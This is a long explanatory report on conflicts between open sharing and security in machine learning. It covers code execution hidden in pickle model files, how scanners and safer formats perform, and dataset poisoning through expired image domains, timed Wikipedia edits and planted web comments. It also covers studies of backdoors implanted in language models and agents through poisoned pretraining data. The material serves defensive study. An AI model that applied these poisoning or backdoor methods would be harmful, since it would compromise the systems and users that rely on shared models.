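# Open sharing and operational security in machine-learning research and deployment

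## What machine-learning researchers share and what security asks of them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The field grew through sharing. Researchers post papers online before peer review, publish their code, and release datasets and trained models for anyone to download and build on. Operational security is the daily practice of finding out what an adversary could use and denying it to them through access limits, checks and monitoring. Unlike open research, it calls for giving few people access, treating outside files with suspicion, and making changes slowly enough for someone to review them.

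Companies now run files that researchers once passed to one another. Hugging Face, the largest website for exchanging models, had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the site. The chipmaker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion. A careless upload or a tampered file on such a site can reach a bank or a hospital as easily as another laboratory.

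### What the field shares

Researchers usually first publish a result as a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The code tends to follow on GitHub, a website for hosting software projects. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, cites a Stanford count of over 5 million AI-related projects there in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, and cautions that a project can be public without being meaningfully open. Researchers also share datasets, the collections of text, images or recordings from which models learn, and benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule for comparing results across groups. Many add a live demo that lets visitors try the model in a web browser. The word "artifact" covers all such files, along with the scripts, configurations and software packages that accompany them.

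Trained models are usually the most expensive artifacts to make. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and they can be stored in a file. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common precision, they take up 56 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model without the maker's permission or knowledge. A company that keeps the file to itself, as Anthropic does with Claude, lets customers send requests over the internet, and it can log or refuse those requests or end the service.

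Models described as "open" differ in how much their developers share. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone may download and run the weights, and open-source when the training data and training code are also released so that others can replicate, modify or study the model. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2, are open-source. Models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron fall in between, because NVIDIA publishes much of the data but not all of it. Full openness is rare among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis of sixteen notable releases, which found none with the account of its training data that the open-source definition requires.

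Whether developers release a model's training data and code along with its weights matters for security. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so someone who has only the weights must run the model and watch what it does. Someone who also has the data and code can look for what went into the model and, with enough money, repeat the training.

Most of this exchange goes through model hubs, websites where people upload and download models and datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for open-weight models since 2019. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026. The site also holds more than a million datasets and well over a million demos, which it calls Spaces.

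Both people and AI agents now upload to Hugging Face. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the hub's own autumn survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). According to the article, users created about 2 million repositories, the folders that hold a project's files, in the first ten months of the year, and roughly one in seven new repositories in September came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

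A large share of those three million models derive from a few others. Some developers fine-tune a trained model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, specialized dataset, so that a general language model becomes, say, a model for reading contracts. Others convert a model to a different file format or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. 凤凰网 reports that developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Use is even more concentrated. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported from the hub's summer figures that 1.5% of model repositories drew 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The hub had 2.96 million models at that point, so 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories. Because of this concentration, a flaw in one popular model spreads widely, but a defender who checked those 44,000 repositories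 would cover nearly everything that people download.

Users often get a model from someone other than its maker, and then they have to trust that third party's work as well. On one day, the hub's list of trending models showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own copy of its V4.1-Flash-1017 model and 1.38 million for a copy that a group called ISTA-DASLab had converted to another format. For a smaller model called flint, the original had 14,000 downloads and a third party's conversion had 178,000. In both cases the conversion had about twelve times as many downloads as the original, though two models on one day don't establish a general rule. The same list included two versions of the DeepSeek model whose names indicated that someone had removed its refusals. DeepSeek can't prevent such changes once the weights are released.

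### Why researchers share it

The scientific reason for sharing is replication. A result is more credible when another group can rerun the code on the same data and get the same number. A model available only through a company's interface can change or disappear between experiments. Researchers' choices fit this reasoning. In the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the field's three main conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网. Price may explain part of that ratio, since open models are often cheaper to run.

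Cost matters even more to those who build products. In *PICKLEBALL*, a study of how to load shared models safely, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers and companies reuse models others have trained because training from scratch takes so much computing. Huang makes the same argument about startups, universities and public institutions. A hospital that could never pay to train its own language model can fine-tune an existing one.

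Open sharing can also help researchers' careers. A public repository displays its likes and downloads to every visitor, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends demos as a way to build a portfolio and to show projects at conferences. Lambert, who builds open models, says one of his motives was that the work offered a distinctive career path for someone who did not start as an insider. A well-known release also helps a laboratory recruit, because candidates can see what they would work on and show what they can do with it.

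Companies also share to "commoditize their complements," as Lambert puts it, using an old phrase from the software business. A firm profits when the things its customers need alongside its product become cheap. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that models run on, and Huang says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. Some supporters of open release also want to keep a few people or organizations from controlling a powerful technology. Huang, Lambert and Hugging Face all have a stake in open release, so their accounts of its benefits are weaker evidence than the volume of reuse.

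Researchers receive most of these rewards when they release their work, and sooner is better. A group earns no citations for searching a repository for forgotten passwords or tracing where a dataset came from, and a successful check has no visible result. Kellas and colleagues describe how these incentives affect defenses. In 2024 PyTorch, the main software library for building models, made a safer way of loading model files its default, but the maintainers of flair, a library for processing text, turned it off in their own code because it blocked their models.

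### What operational security requires

Security specialists usually have three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, such as unpublished weights, patient records in a training set, or a password. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without authorization, so the model on the disk is the one its maker trained. Availability means that systems and data are there when people need them. An attacker who steals weights breaks confidentiality, one who slips false examples into a dataset breaks integrity, and one who wipes a computing cluster breaks availability.

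Publishing a model gives up the confidentiality of its weights on purpose. It improves availability, since thousands of people hold copies. Its effect on integrity is mixed because outsiders may notice that a file is wrong, but a bad copy spreads as easily as a good one, and nobody can recall every copy.

Daily security work starts with least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. A script that reads a dataset should not be able to delete it. Network separation applies a similar idea to machines. A computer used to try out a stranger's model should have no route to the one that stores the payroll, so that if the model is malicious, the damage stays on that computer.

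Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a person or program into a system. Anyone who has one can act as its owner, so good practice keeps credentials out of code, limits what each one can do and how long it lasts, and makes it easy to cancel one without stopping everyone's work. Checking inputs means treating a file from outside as unsafe until someone has established where it came from, confirmed that it matches what its maker published, and scanned it or opened it in isolation. These measures sometimes fail, so an organization also needs incident response, which requires logs that show who did what, a person with the authority to shut things down, and a plan that the staff have practiced.

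Hugging Face supplies or sells tools for much of this. Its *Hub documentation* covers access tokens, access controls for organizations, signed changes and malware scanning, and its current menu lists single sign-on and audit logs under subscription plans. Having these tools isn't enough, because someone must still choose the narrower token or read the log. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle, one point behind the most common complaint, the cost of computing. Because the survey combines three concerns in one answer, the share who worry about attackers in particular may be much smaller.

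### Where the two collide

The habits of sharing and of security conflict at three points.

- **Disclosure.** Sharing outward reveals things. Some of them the researcher means to reveal, such as a method or a set of weights, and must decide whether a rival or an attacker would gain too much from them. Others go out by accident along with the intended files.
- **Untrusted content.** Using other people's artifacts lets their contents in. A shared dataset may hold planted examples, a package may carry malware, and some model files can run code on the machine that loads them. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers also borrow tricks from ordinary software, among them typosquatting, which means uploading a file under a name one slip of the keyboard away from a trusted one.
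- **Wide access.** Fast, open work inside a laboratory gives many people and programs access to many things. Colleagues share accounts and storage so that nobody has to wait for permission, and an intruder who takes over any one account inherits all that it can reach.

The two cultures also have common ground, since open-source software and cryptography both rely on outsiders to find mistakes. In *No More Secret Sauce!*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Saxe (2021) asked security companies to follow cryptography's example by publishing their machine-learning models and testing them on shared benchmarks.

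### An ordinary project

For example, a doctoral student at a university hospital might want a program that routes incoming patient letters to the right department. Her project is ordinary, and she would face all three conflicts before it ended.

She begins by downloading an open-weight model. The original is too large for her graphics card, so she picks a compressed copy from an account she has never heard of. This file is untrusted content, and any code hidden in it runs with her permissions on a machine that may be able to reach the hospital's network. She could choose a format that stores only numbers, compare the file with one from a source she trusts, and load it on an isolated computer. These precautions take little effort if someone has already set up the isolated computer, but much more if she has to argue for one.

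Next she adds a public dataset of sample letters. She can load it with one line of code using the hub's software library, which can also stream a dataset too large for her disk during training. She may never open the data. Mislabeled or planted letters would then change what her model learns without causing an error message, so the dataset too is untrusted content, and it puts integrity at risk. To improve the results, she adds two thousand real letters from the hospital, which also puts confidentiality at risk.

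She trains the model in a notebook, a document that combines code, its output and written notes and lets her run the code one piece at a time. The download needs an access token, so she pastes hers into the top of the notebook. She uses the same token for everything, and it can write to her whole group's repositories as well as read from them. Her supervisor wants to look at the results from home, so she makes the notebook server reachable from the internet and leaves off the login page because it had been giving trouble. Both choices show the conflict over wide access, which makes her work easier but less secure. A read-only token, kept outside the notebook, and a server behind the university's login would remove most of the danger, though she would have to fill in a form and perhaps wait a day.

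After the paper is accepted, she publishes the notebook, the fine-tuned weights and a demo, which creates several disclosure problems. The notebook still contains her token, and its saved output includes a few lines from real letters that she printed to check that the data loaded correctly. The weights may also reproduce passages from the letters if someone prompts the model in the right way. When a colleague points out the token, she deletes it and uploads a clean version, but the hub keeps a history of every change, so anyone can still find the old version. She has to cancel the token to make it useless, and she has no equivalent remedy for the letters.

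By then, engineers at a clinic in another city may have downloaded her model from an account they had never heard of.

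## Shared models that can run code when loaded

The doctoral student's compressed model could hide code because of how Python, the main programming language of machine learning, saves objects to disk. Python's pickle module can write almost any object in a program's memory to a file and rebuild it later. Researchers adopted it for models because it was convenient and PyTorch relied on it. A plain table of numbers could hold a model's weights, but a pickle file is a small program that lists the steps for rebuilding the model. Python carries out those steps when someone loads the file.

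### Loading a pickle file, step by step

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a page of the hub's documentation, lists the contents of a pickle file that stores a single phrase. The file's five instructions give its version, give its length, put the phrase in memory, note it for later use, and stop. That file is harmless, but the format also has instructions that look up and call functions in the computer's Python software.

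While it works through the file, Python keeps its values in a stack, adding new ones on top and taking them off again. Suppose someone writes a file that contains no model and only prints a line. Loading it goes like this:

1. Python puts two pieces of text on the stack: "builtins", the name of its basic toolkit, and "print".
2. The next instruction takes both off, finds the function they name, and puts that function on the stack.
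3. Python adds the text "Hello from the model file" and packs it as the function's input.
4. An instruction called REDUCE takes the function and its input off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. The line appears on the screen.
5. The last instruction hands whatever is on top of the stack to the program that asked for the model.

The line appears at the fourth step, before the program has received anything it could check, so inspecting the loaded model comes too late. An attacker would replace "print" with a function that runs operating-system commands with all the permissions of the person loading the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a file in which such a call comes first and deletes everything on the machine.

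Legitimate software uses the same instructions. A library's author can give a type of object a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its input. Pickle writes both into the file and calls the function when the file is loaded, for instance to read a block of weights back into memory. Python's maintainers can't remove function calls from the format without breaking ordinary models. According to Kellas and colleagues, people have publicized the danger since 2011.

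Pickle isn't the only format that can run code when loaded. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen formats and found that pickle and four close relatives can run any Python code. Four formats from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries can also carry code, though with more obstacles. The team knew of no way to inject code into the other six, which included the format of NumPy, a library for numerical work. Researchers have since found malicious NumPy files. A NumPy file can contain a pickle, which will load if the user's settings allow it.

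### Models that need their own Python files

A model can also include a program in a separate file. Weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them. For common designs, that code is already in a library such as Hugging Face's transformers. Researchers who invent a new design put their own Python files in the repository next to the weights so that users don't have to rewrite the code. To load such a model, the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them with the user's full permissions.

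*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common custom code is on five model-sharing platforms. The study counted a repository if it had the tag for custom code or contained a file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories (1.74%) met this definition. The shares were 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub used custom code. The low share on Hugging Face understates how often users encounter the setting, because people tend to want to try new designs. New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

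The team then examined the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. Their tools found a lot of careless programming but no clear malware. On Hugging Face, 78% of one tool's findings concerned a single low-risk habit, and 83% of the matches to a set of malware signatures involved a file format for 3D graphics. More seriously, the code fetched further files from the hub unsafely in 3,803 places. Someone who later changed those files could change what ran on the user's machine.

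As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms that documented automatic scanning of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution, PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository, and ModelScope warned users only after the download. OpenCSG documented neither scans nor warnings. None of the five fully isolated custom code while it ran. Siddiq and colleagues describe widespread reliance on unsafe defaults, and on most of these platforms safety depends on whether the user understands one setting.

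Many users don't understand the setting that lets a shared model run code when loaded. In a study of 612 posts and code discussions about it, some developers thought it only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model, or assumed that it worked the same way everywhere. Other developers understood the setting and refused to use it, and some of them copied and edited the files by hand to avoid it. People who post about a setting have usually had trouble with it, so these discussions can't show how common each mistake is among all users.

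Choosing a fixed version is still a sensible precaution because it prevents the code from changing after the user has read it, but the user has to read it first.

### How many malicious models researchers have found

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. MalHug took model files apart without running them, traced how data moved through any suspicious code, and compared the code with known attack patterns. Human reviewers then examined the results. By July 2024, the team had checked 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,800, along with nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a related format. Zhao and colleagues note that some of the code came from researchers demonstrating that an attack was possible.

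Later teams loaded the models and observed their behavior. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025 and found 23 malicious files, about one in 3,400. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used their tool, ModelShield, to check 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models checked from that platform. By August 19 they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones.

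These rates rise over time, but the studies differ too much to establish a trend. Digregorio and colleagues looked only at file types that can carry code, which raises their rate, and Ali and Case looked only at new uploads. The teams also used different detectors.

Ali and Case count only four of their 146 files as real-world malware aimed at the public. One was disguised as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 and opened a connection that let an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. When they found it, it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

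Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, after scanning 1.41 million repositories, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). The flagged models were about 3.7% of the repositories, nearly a hundred times the rate that Ali and Case confirmed on the same site. The two rates measure different things, because Protect AI flags files for inspection and most flagged files turn out to be harmless.

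### Safer ways to load a model

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no instructions, so nothing in the file can call a function. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which gives the name and type of each block of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. The format has been through independent security audits. It leaves out the model's design, which has to come from a library or from the repository's own Python files. If a repository needs `trust_remote_code`, loading the model still runs those Python files, even when the numbers are stored in safetensors.

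Weights-only loading, PyTorch's default since November 2024, keeps the pickle format but limits which functions a file can call. The loader allows a short list, enough to rebuild arrays of numbers, and stops if the file calls any other function. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model this loader would reject. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Many of the rejected functions came from well-known libraries, so a rejection alone is not evidence of malice.

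Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to refuse fewer harmless models by making a separate list of permitted functions for each library. The program reads the library's source code, starting from the kind of model the user expects to load. It finds every type of object that such a model can contain and lists the functions needed to rebuild them. A replacement for pickle then enforces the list. When a file names something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps because models often contain leftover training records that nobody needs afterward.

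PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make a list, and enforcing the list slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. The team had to edit the source code of five of the sixteen libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them. *SafePickle* (2026) argues that making policies library by library doesn't scale, and proposes a machine-learning detector instead.

Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. Most read its instructions without running them and search for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, can check against a list of safe functions instead. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that a developer can enforce that list during loading with one line of code. ModelShield runs the model in isolation and records every request it makes to open a file, start a program or use the network.

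### How well the defenses work

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models to test PickleBall, and other teams have reused the collection. The table combines their results with those of Ali and Case.

| Defense | Method | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Harmless models stopped or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loading | Allows one short list of functions | 84 | 95 |
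| PickleBall | Allows a separate list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Searches for dangerous functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan, used by Hugging Face | Searches for dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan, from Protect AI | Searches for dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches its behavior | 47 | 0 |

In the last column, a false alarm from a scanner produces a warning that the user can investigate or ignore, while a false alarm from a restricted loader stops the model from loading. How often a restricted loader wrongly rejects a model depends on the library. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models made with flair, the text-processing library whose maintainers had turned weights-only loading off, but only 15 of 51 for YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. Weights-only loading accepted none of the models for either library.

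ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than the count suggests. In 23 of them, the hidden code ran but did nothing harmful, and in 16 of those it only printed some text, like the example above. Whether these cases count as attacks depends on the definition, because the code did no harm but showed that the file's author could have run anything.

Digregorio and colleagues rescored a slightly corrected version of the collection in 2026, moving 21 such files to the harmless group. PickleBall's false-alarm rate rose from 20.5% to 26.5%. Their own tool, which monitors behavior as ModelShield does, went from missing 26.2% of malicious files to missing none. Each team's definition suits its own design, so an accuracy figure for any of these tools means little unless readers know how the files were labeled.

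A tool's results also depend on how the tester runs it. Ali and Case used Fickling as a scanner, and it caught 2 of the 84 malicious models while flagging every harmless one. Digregorio and colleagues used an earlier version as a guard during loading, and it caught every malicious model but blocked 96 harmless ones.

ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelAudit did worse on new files than on this collection, whose malicious models had been public for some time. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in spring 2026, ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. Fickling caught 80%, doing much better than it had on the older collection. ModelShield caught all 41, but only because it had found them originally. A fairer test used 10,000 models that the other scanners had also searched. Those scanners found eight truly malicious models, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

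Running a model is slow too. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. At that rate, it would need nearly two years to process the 3.2 million on Hugging Face. A hub could run many copies at once, but would have to pay for them.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical hub has one million models, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner detects 95% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The scanner would flag 95 malicious models and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alerts would be real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take the hub's staff almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person.

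Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than catching more of the malicious models. A scanner that caught all 100 malicious models would add only five true alerts and leave the 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, so roughly half of all alerts would be real.

Ali and Case found the same problem with real models. On their sample of 10,000, the conventional scanners together flagged 565 models. Checking by hand showed that all but the eight malicious ones were false alarms, so about one alert in 70 was real. MalHug's first filter had a similar weakness. It found 4,639 uses of risky functions in models and dataset scripts, but 91% of them involved `getattr`, a common Python function which the reviewers never found used in an attack. People who see this many false warnings may start to ignore real ones too.

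### Settings that sound safe

In a 2025 paper, Digregorio and colleagues tested two methods of loading models that were presented as secure. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks. The other was Skops, a format advertised in its documentation as secure storage for models made with the scikit-learn library. The team found three flaws in each that let a model file run any code its author chose. In one case, safe mode had no effect on an older file format, and Keras gave no warning. The developers of both projects have since fixed the flaws.

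The team did not attack PyTorch's weights-only loading or ONNX, a format that limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations, but judged from the documentation that both give an attacker fewer options. Nobody in the study broke either one, but this is weaker evidence of security than surviving an attack. Google's security team, which handled one of the Keras reports, told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

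The researchers also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Those 53 rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running four short programs. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number worried about hidden code from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting, which restricts the file more tightly, raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0. The name "safe mode" may explain part of the difference. The respondents also knew that weights-only loading would require them to get the model's design separately, possibly by importing someone else's code, and they may reasonably have counted that as a risk.

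The 5.9 is itself surprising because it was the score for loading a pickle file with no restrictions. PyTorch's warning about that method, which the SANS Internet Storm Center reproduces, ends with "Only load data you trust."

Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans uploads, such as Hugging Face. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so it can't represent the whole field. Still, these respondents trusted scanning more than its performance justified. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test files to Hugging Face with the company's permission, the site labeled some malicious files "Safe" and some harmless ones "Unsafe". It can label a file "Safe" simply because none of the scanners could interpret it.

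### How far safer formats have spread

Estimates of how far people have moved away from pickle depend on what researchers count. Zhao and colleagues looked at file types across almost all of Hugging Face in July 2024 and estimated that more than 55% of models were pickle-based. Kellas and colleagues looked only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% of those contained a pickle file in March 2025.

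Downloads are a third measure of how widely pickle is used. Repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month, while those with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion. Someone could cite the combined 2.1 billion as evidence that pickle persists, or cite as progress the fact that about four-fifths of those downloads went to repositories that also offered the safer format. The totals don't show which format people loaded from repositories that offered both.

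A repository can have a safetensors file without its developer having decided to switch formats. Anyone can use a Hugging Face tool to convert a PyTorch model in any public repository and offer the new file to the repository's owner. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. They found that many adoptions came from automated conversion, and that most owners who received an offer from the tool ignored it. Repositories that add a safetensors file often keep the old pickle file too, as Kellas and colleagues point out, and anyone can still download and load it.

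## Shared datasets: tampering, leaked secrets and recall

A dataset stored as plain text or images can't run code when someone loads it, but planted examples are still a danger. They are even harder to find in a large dataset than in the doctoral student's sample letters. Much of the text that trains language models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Millions of site owners can change those pages at any time. Researchers filter the archive into smaller datasets such as FineWeb, and other people copy, combine and filter those again. Nobody in this chain can read more than a tiny sample, and few people compare their copy with the original. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that an attacker can quietly alter a small part of a shared dataset and mislead every system that learns from it.

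### Links that change after publication

Large image datasets are often published as a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures themselves. This saves the maintainer from storing hundreds of terabytes and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. However, the pictures at those addresses may change after the list is published. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. People who download the dataset after that get the buyer's pictures with the original captions.

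In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked the prices of the expired ones to measure how easily someone could take them over. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 pictures in the first or 75,000 in the second. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, and some of the domains had expired by then.

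The attack only works if people still download the pictures, so the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. It counted a download only when requests from one IP address covered at least 90% of the pictures the team controlled in a dataset, and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. Even by this strict rule, it counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The team sent back error messages instead of pictures, so nobody's data changed.

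They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, about one in 400,000. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of the trials. In a second test, they tried to make a filter for sexual content flag a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, only one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

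Datasets that store their own text have a related weakness. English Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and many language datasets include it. The copying software went through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the published copy would keep the edit even after volunteers had corrected the live page. The team estimated that 6.5% of articles could have carried a bad edit into the copy, though limits on how fast people can edit would have lowered the figure. They recommended copying articles in random order, or waiting a day and adding the volunteers' corrections before publication. In their data, volunteers had reversed about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day.

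### Checksums and harmless changes

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If even one pixel of a picture changes, the checksum changes too, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly make a different picture with the same checksum. The maintainer of a link list can compute a checksum for each picture when collecting it and publish the checksum beside the link. The user's software computes it again after the download and discards any picture that doesn't match. This blocks the expired-domain attack, provided the original picture was sound.

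Websites often change their pictures for innocent reasons, such as to shrink them, crop them or save them in a newer format. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of this using an original 2018 copy of the dataset, which had 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their checksums. A strict check would therefore have thrown away 1.8 million pictures and left the user with a third of the dataset, to guard against an attack that the team had not seen anyone make. Perceptual checksums, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the data, but they are weaker because an attacker can design a harmful picture that passes.

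Checksums also do nothing unless the download software checks them. Two older face datasets had published checksums, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added checksums, and the team wrote an option to verify them for img2dataset, the most widely used downloader. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no checksums.

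The same figures imply a problem for replication even without an attacker. Two groups that download pictures from the same list of links five years apart will train on different sets of pictures. The second group can use checksums to detect which pictures have changed, but not to recover the originals.

### How many planted documents it takes

Checksums can't help with text that was already bad when someone collected it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack because they train on so much text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data of each of 72 language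 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the trigger does.

Models of every size trained on data containing 250 poisoned documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

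However, producing gibberish is easy to learn and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A different backdoor slowly weakened when they trained the models on more clean text.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous behavior and included the later training. They built agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In the original training text, they planted passages meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, and they kept all the later training data clean. They counted a test prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. When planted text made up 0.1% of the original text, the most effective trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts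 for a model with 4 billion weights and on 13.1% for one with 600 million. Another kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the larger model.

In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents, so the results don't mean that 250 would be enough to take over an agent. When the team cut the number to 2,500 and used the weaker trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behavior they want to produce. The rise with model size is concerning for commercial models, which are much larger, but nobody has published the same test on one.

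An attacker must also get the documents into the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could do this by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages. On their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the software that prepares a public training dataset. The step that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset. Automated commenting could reach that number, although the estimate leaves out some of the websites' spam defenses.

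Graf and colleagues then trained models on planted claims that one company was better than its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the claims raised the preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After the model was trained as an assistant on clean data, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the claims. The effect faded more in large models than in small ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models. The results may differ because one group planted a general preference and the other planted a backdoor. Ordinary training conversations may weaken a general preference, but they rarely include a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to remove the backdoor.

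Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data sources and filters let an attacker test text against the filters before planting it. They did not measure how much this helps an attacker. Their own study depended on the same openness, since they could test only released filters.

### Bad text that is already in the archives

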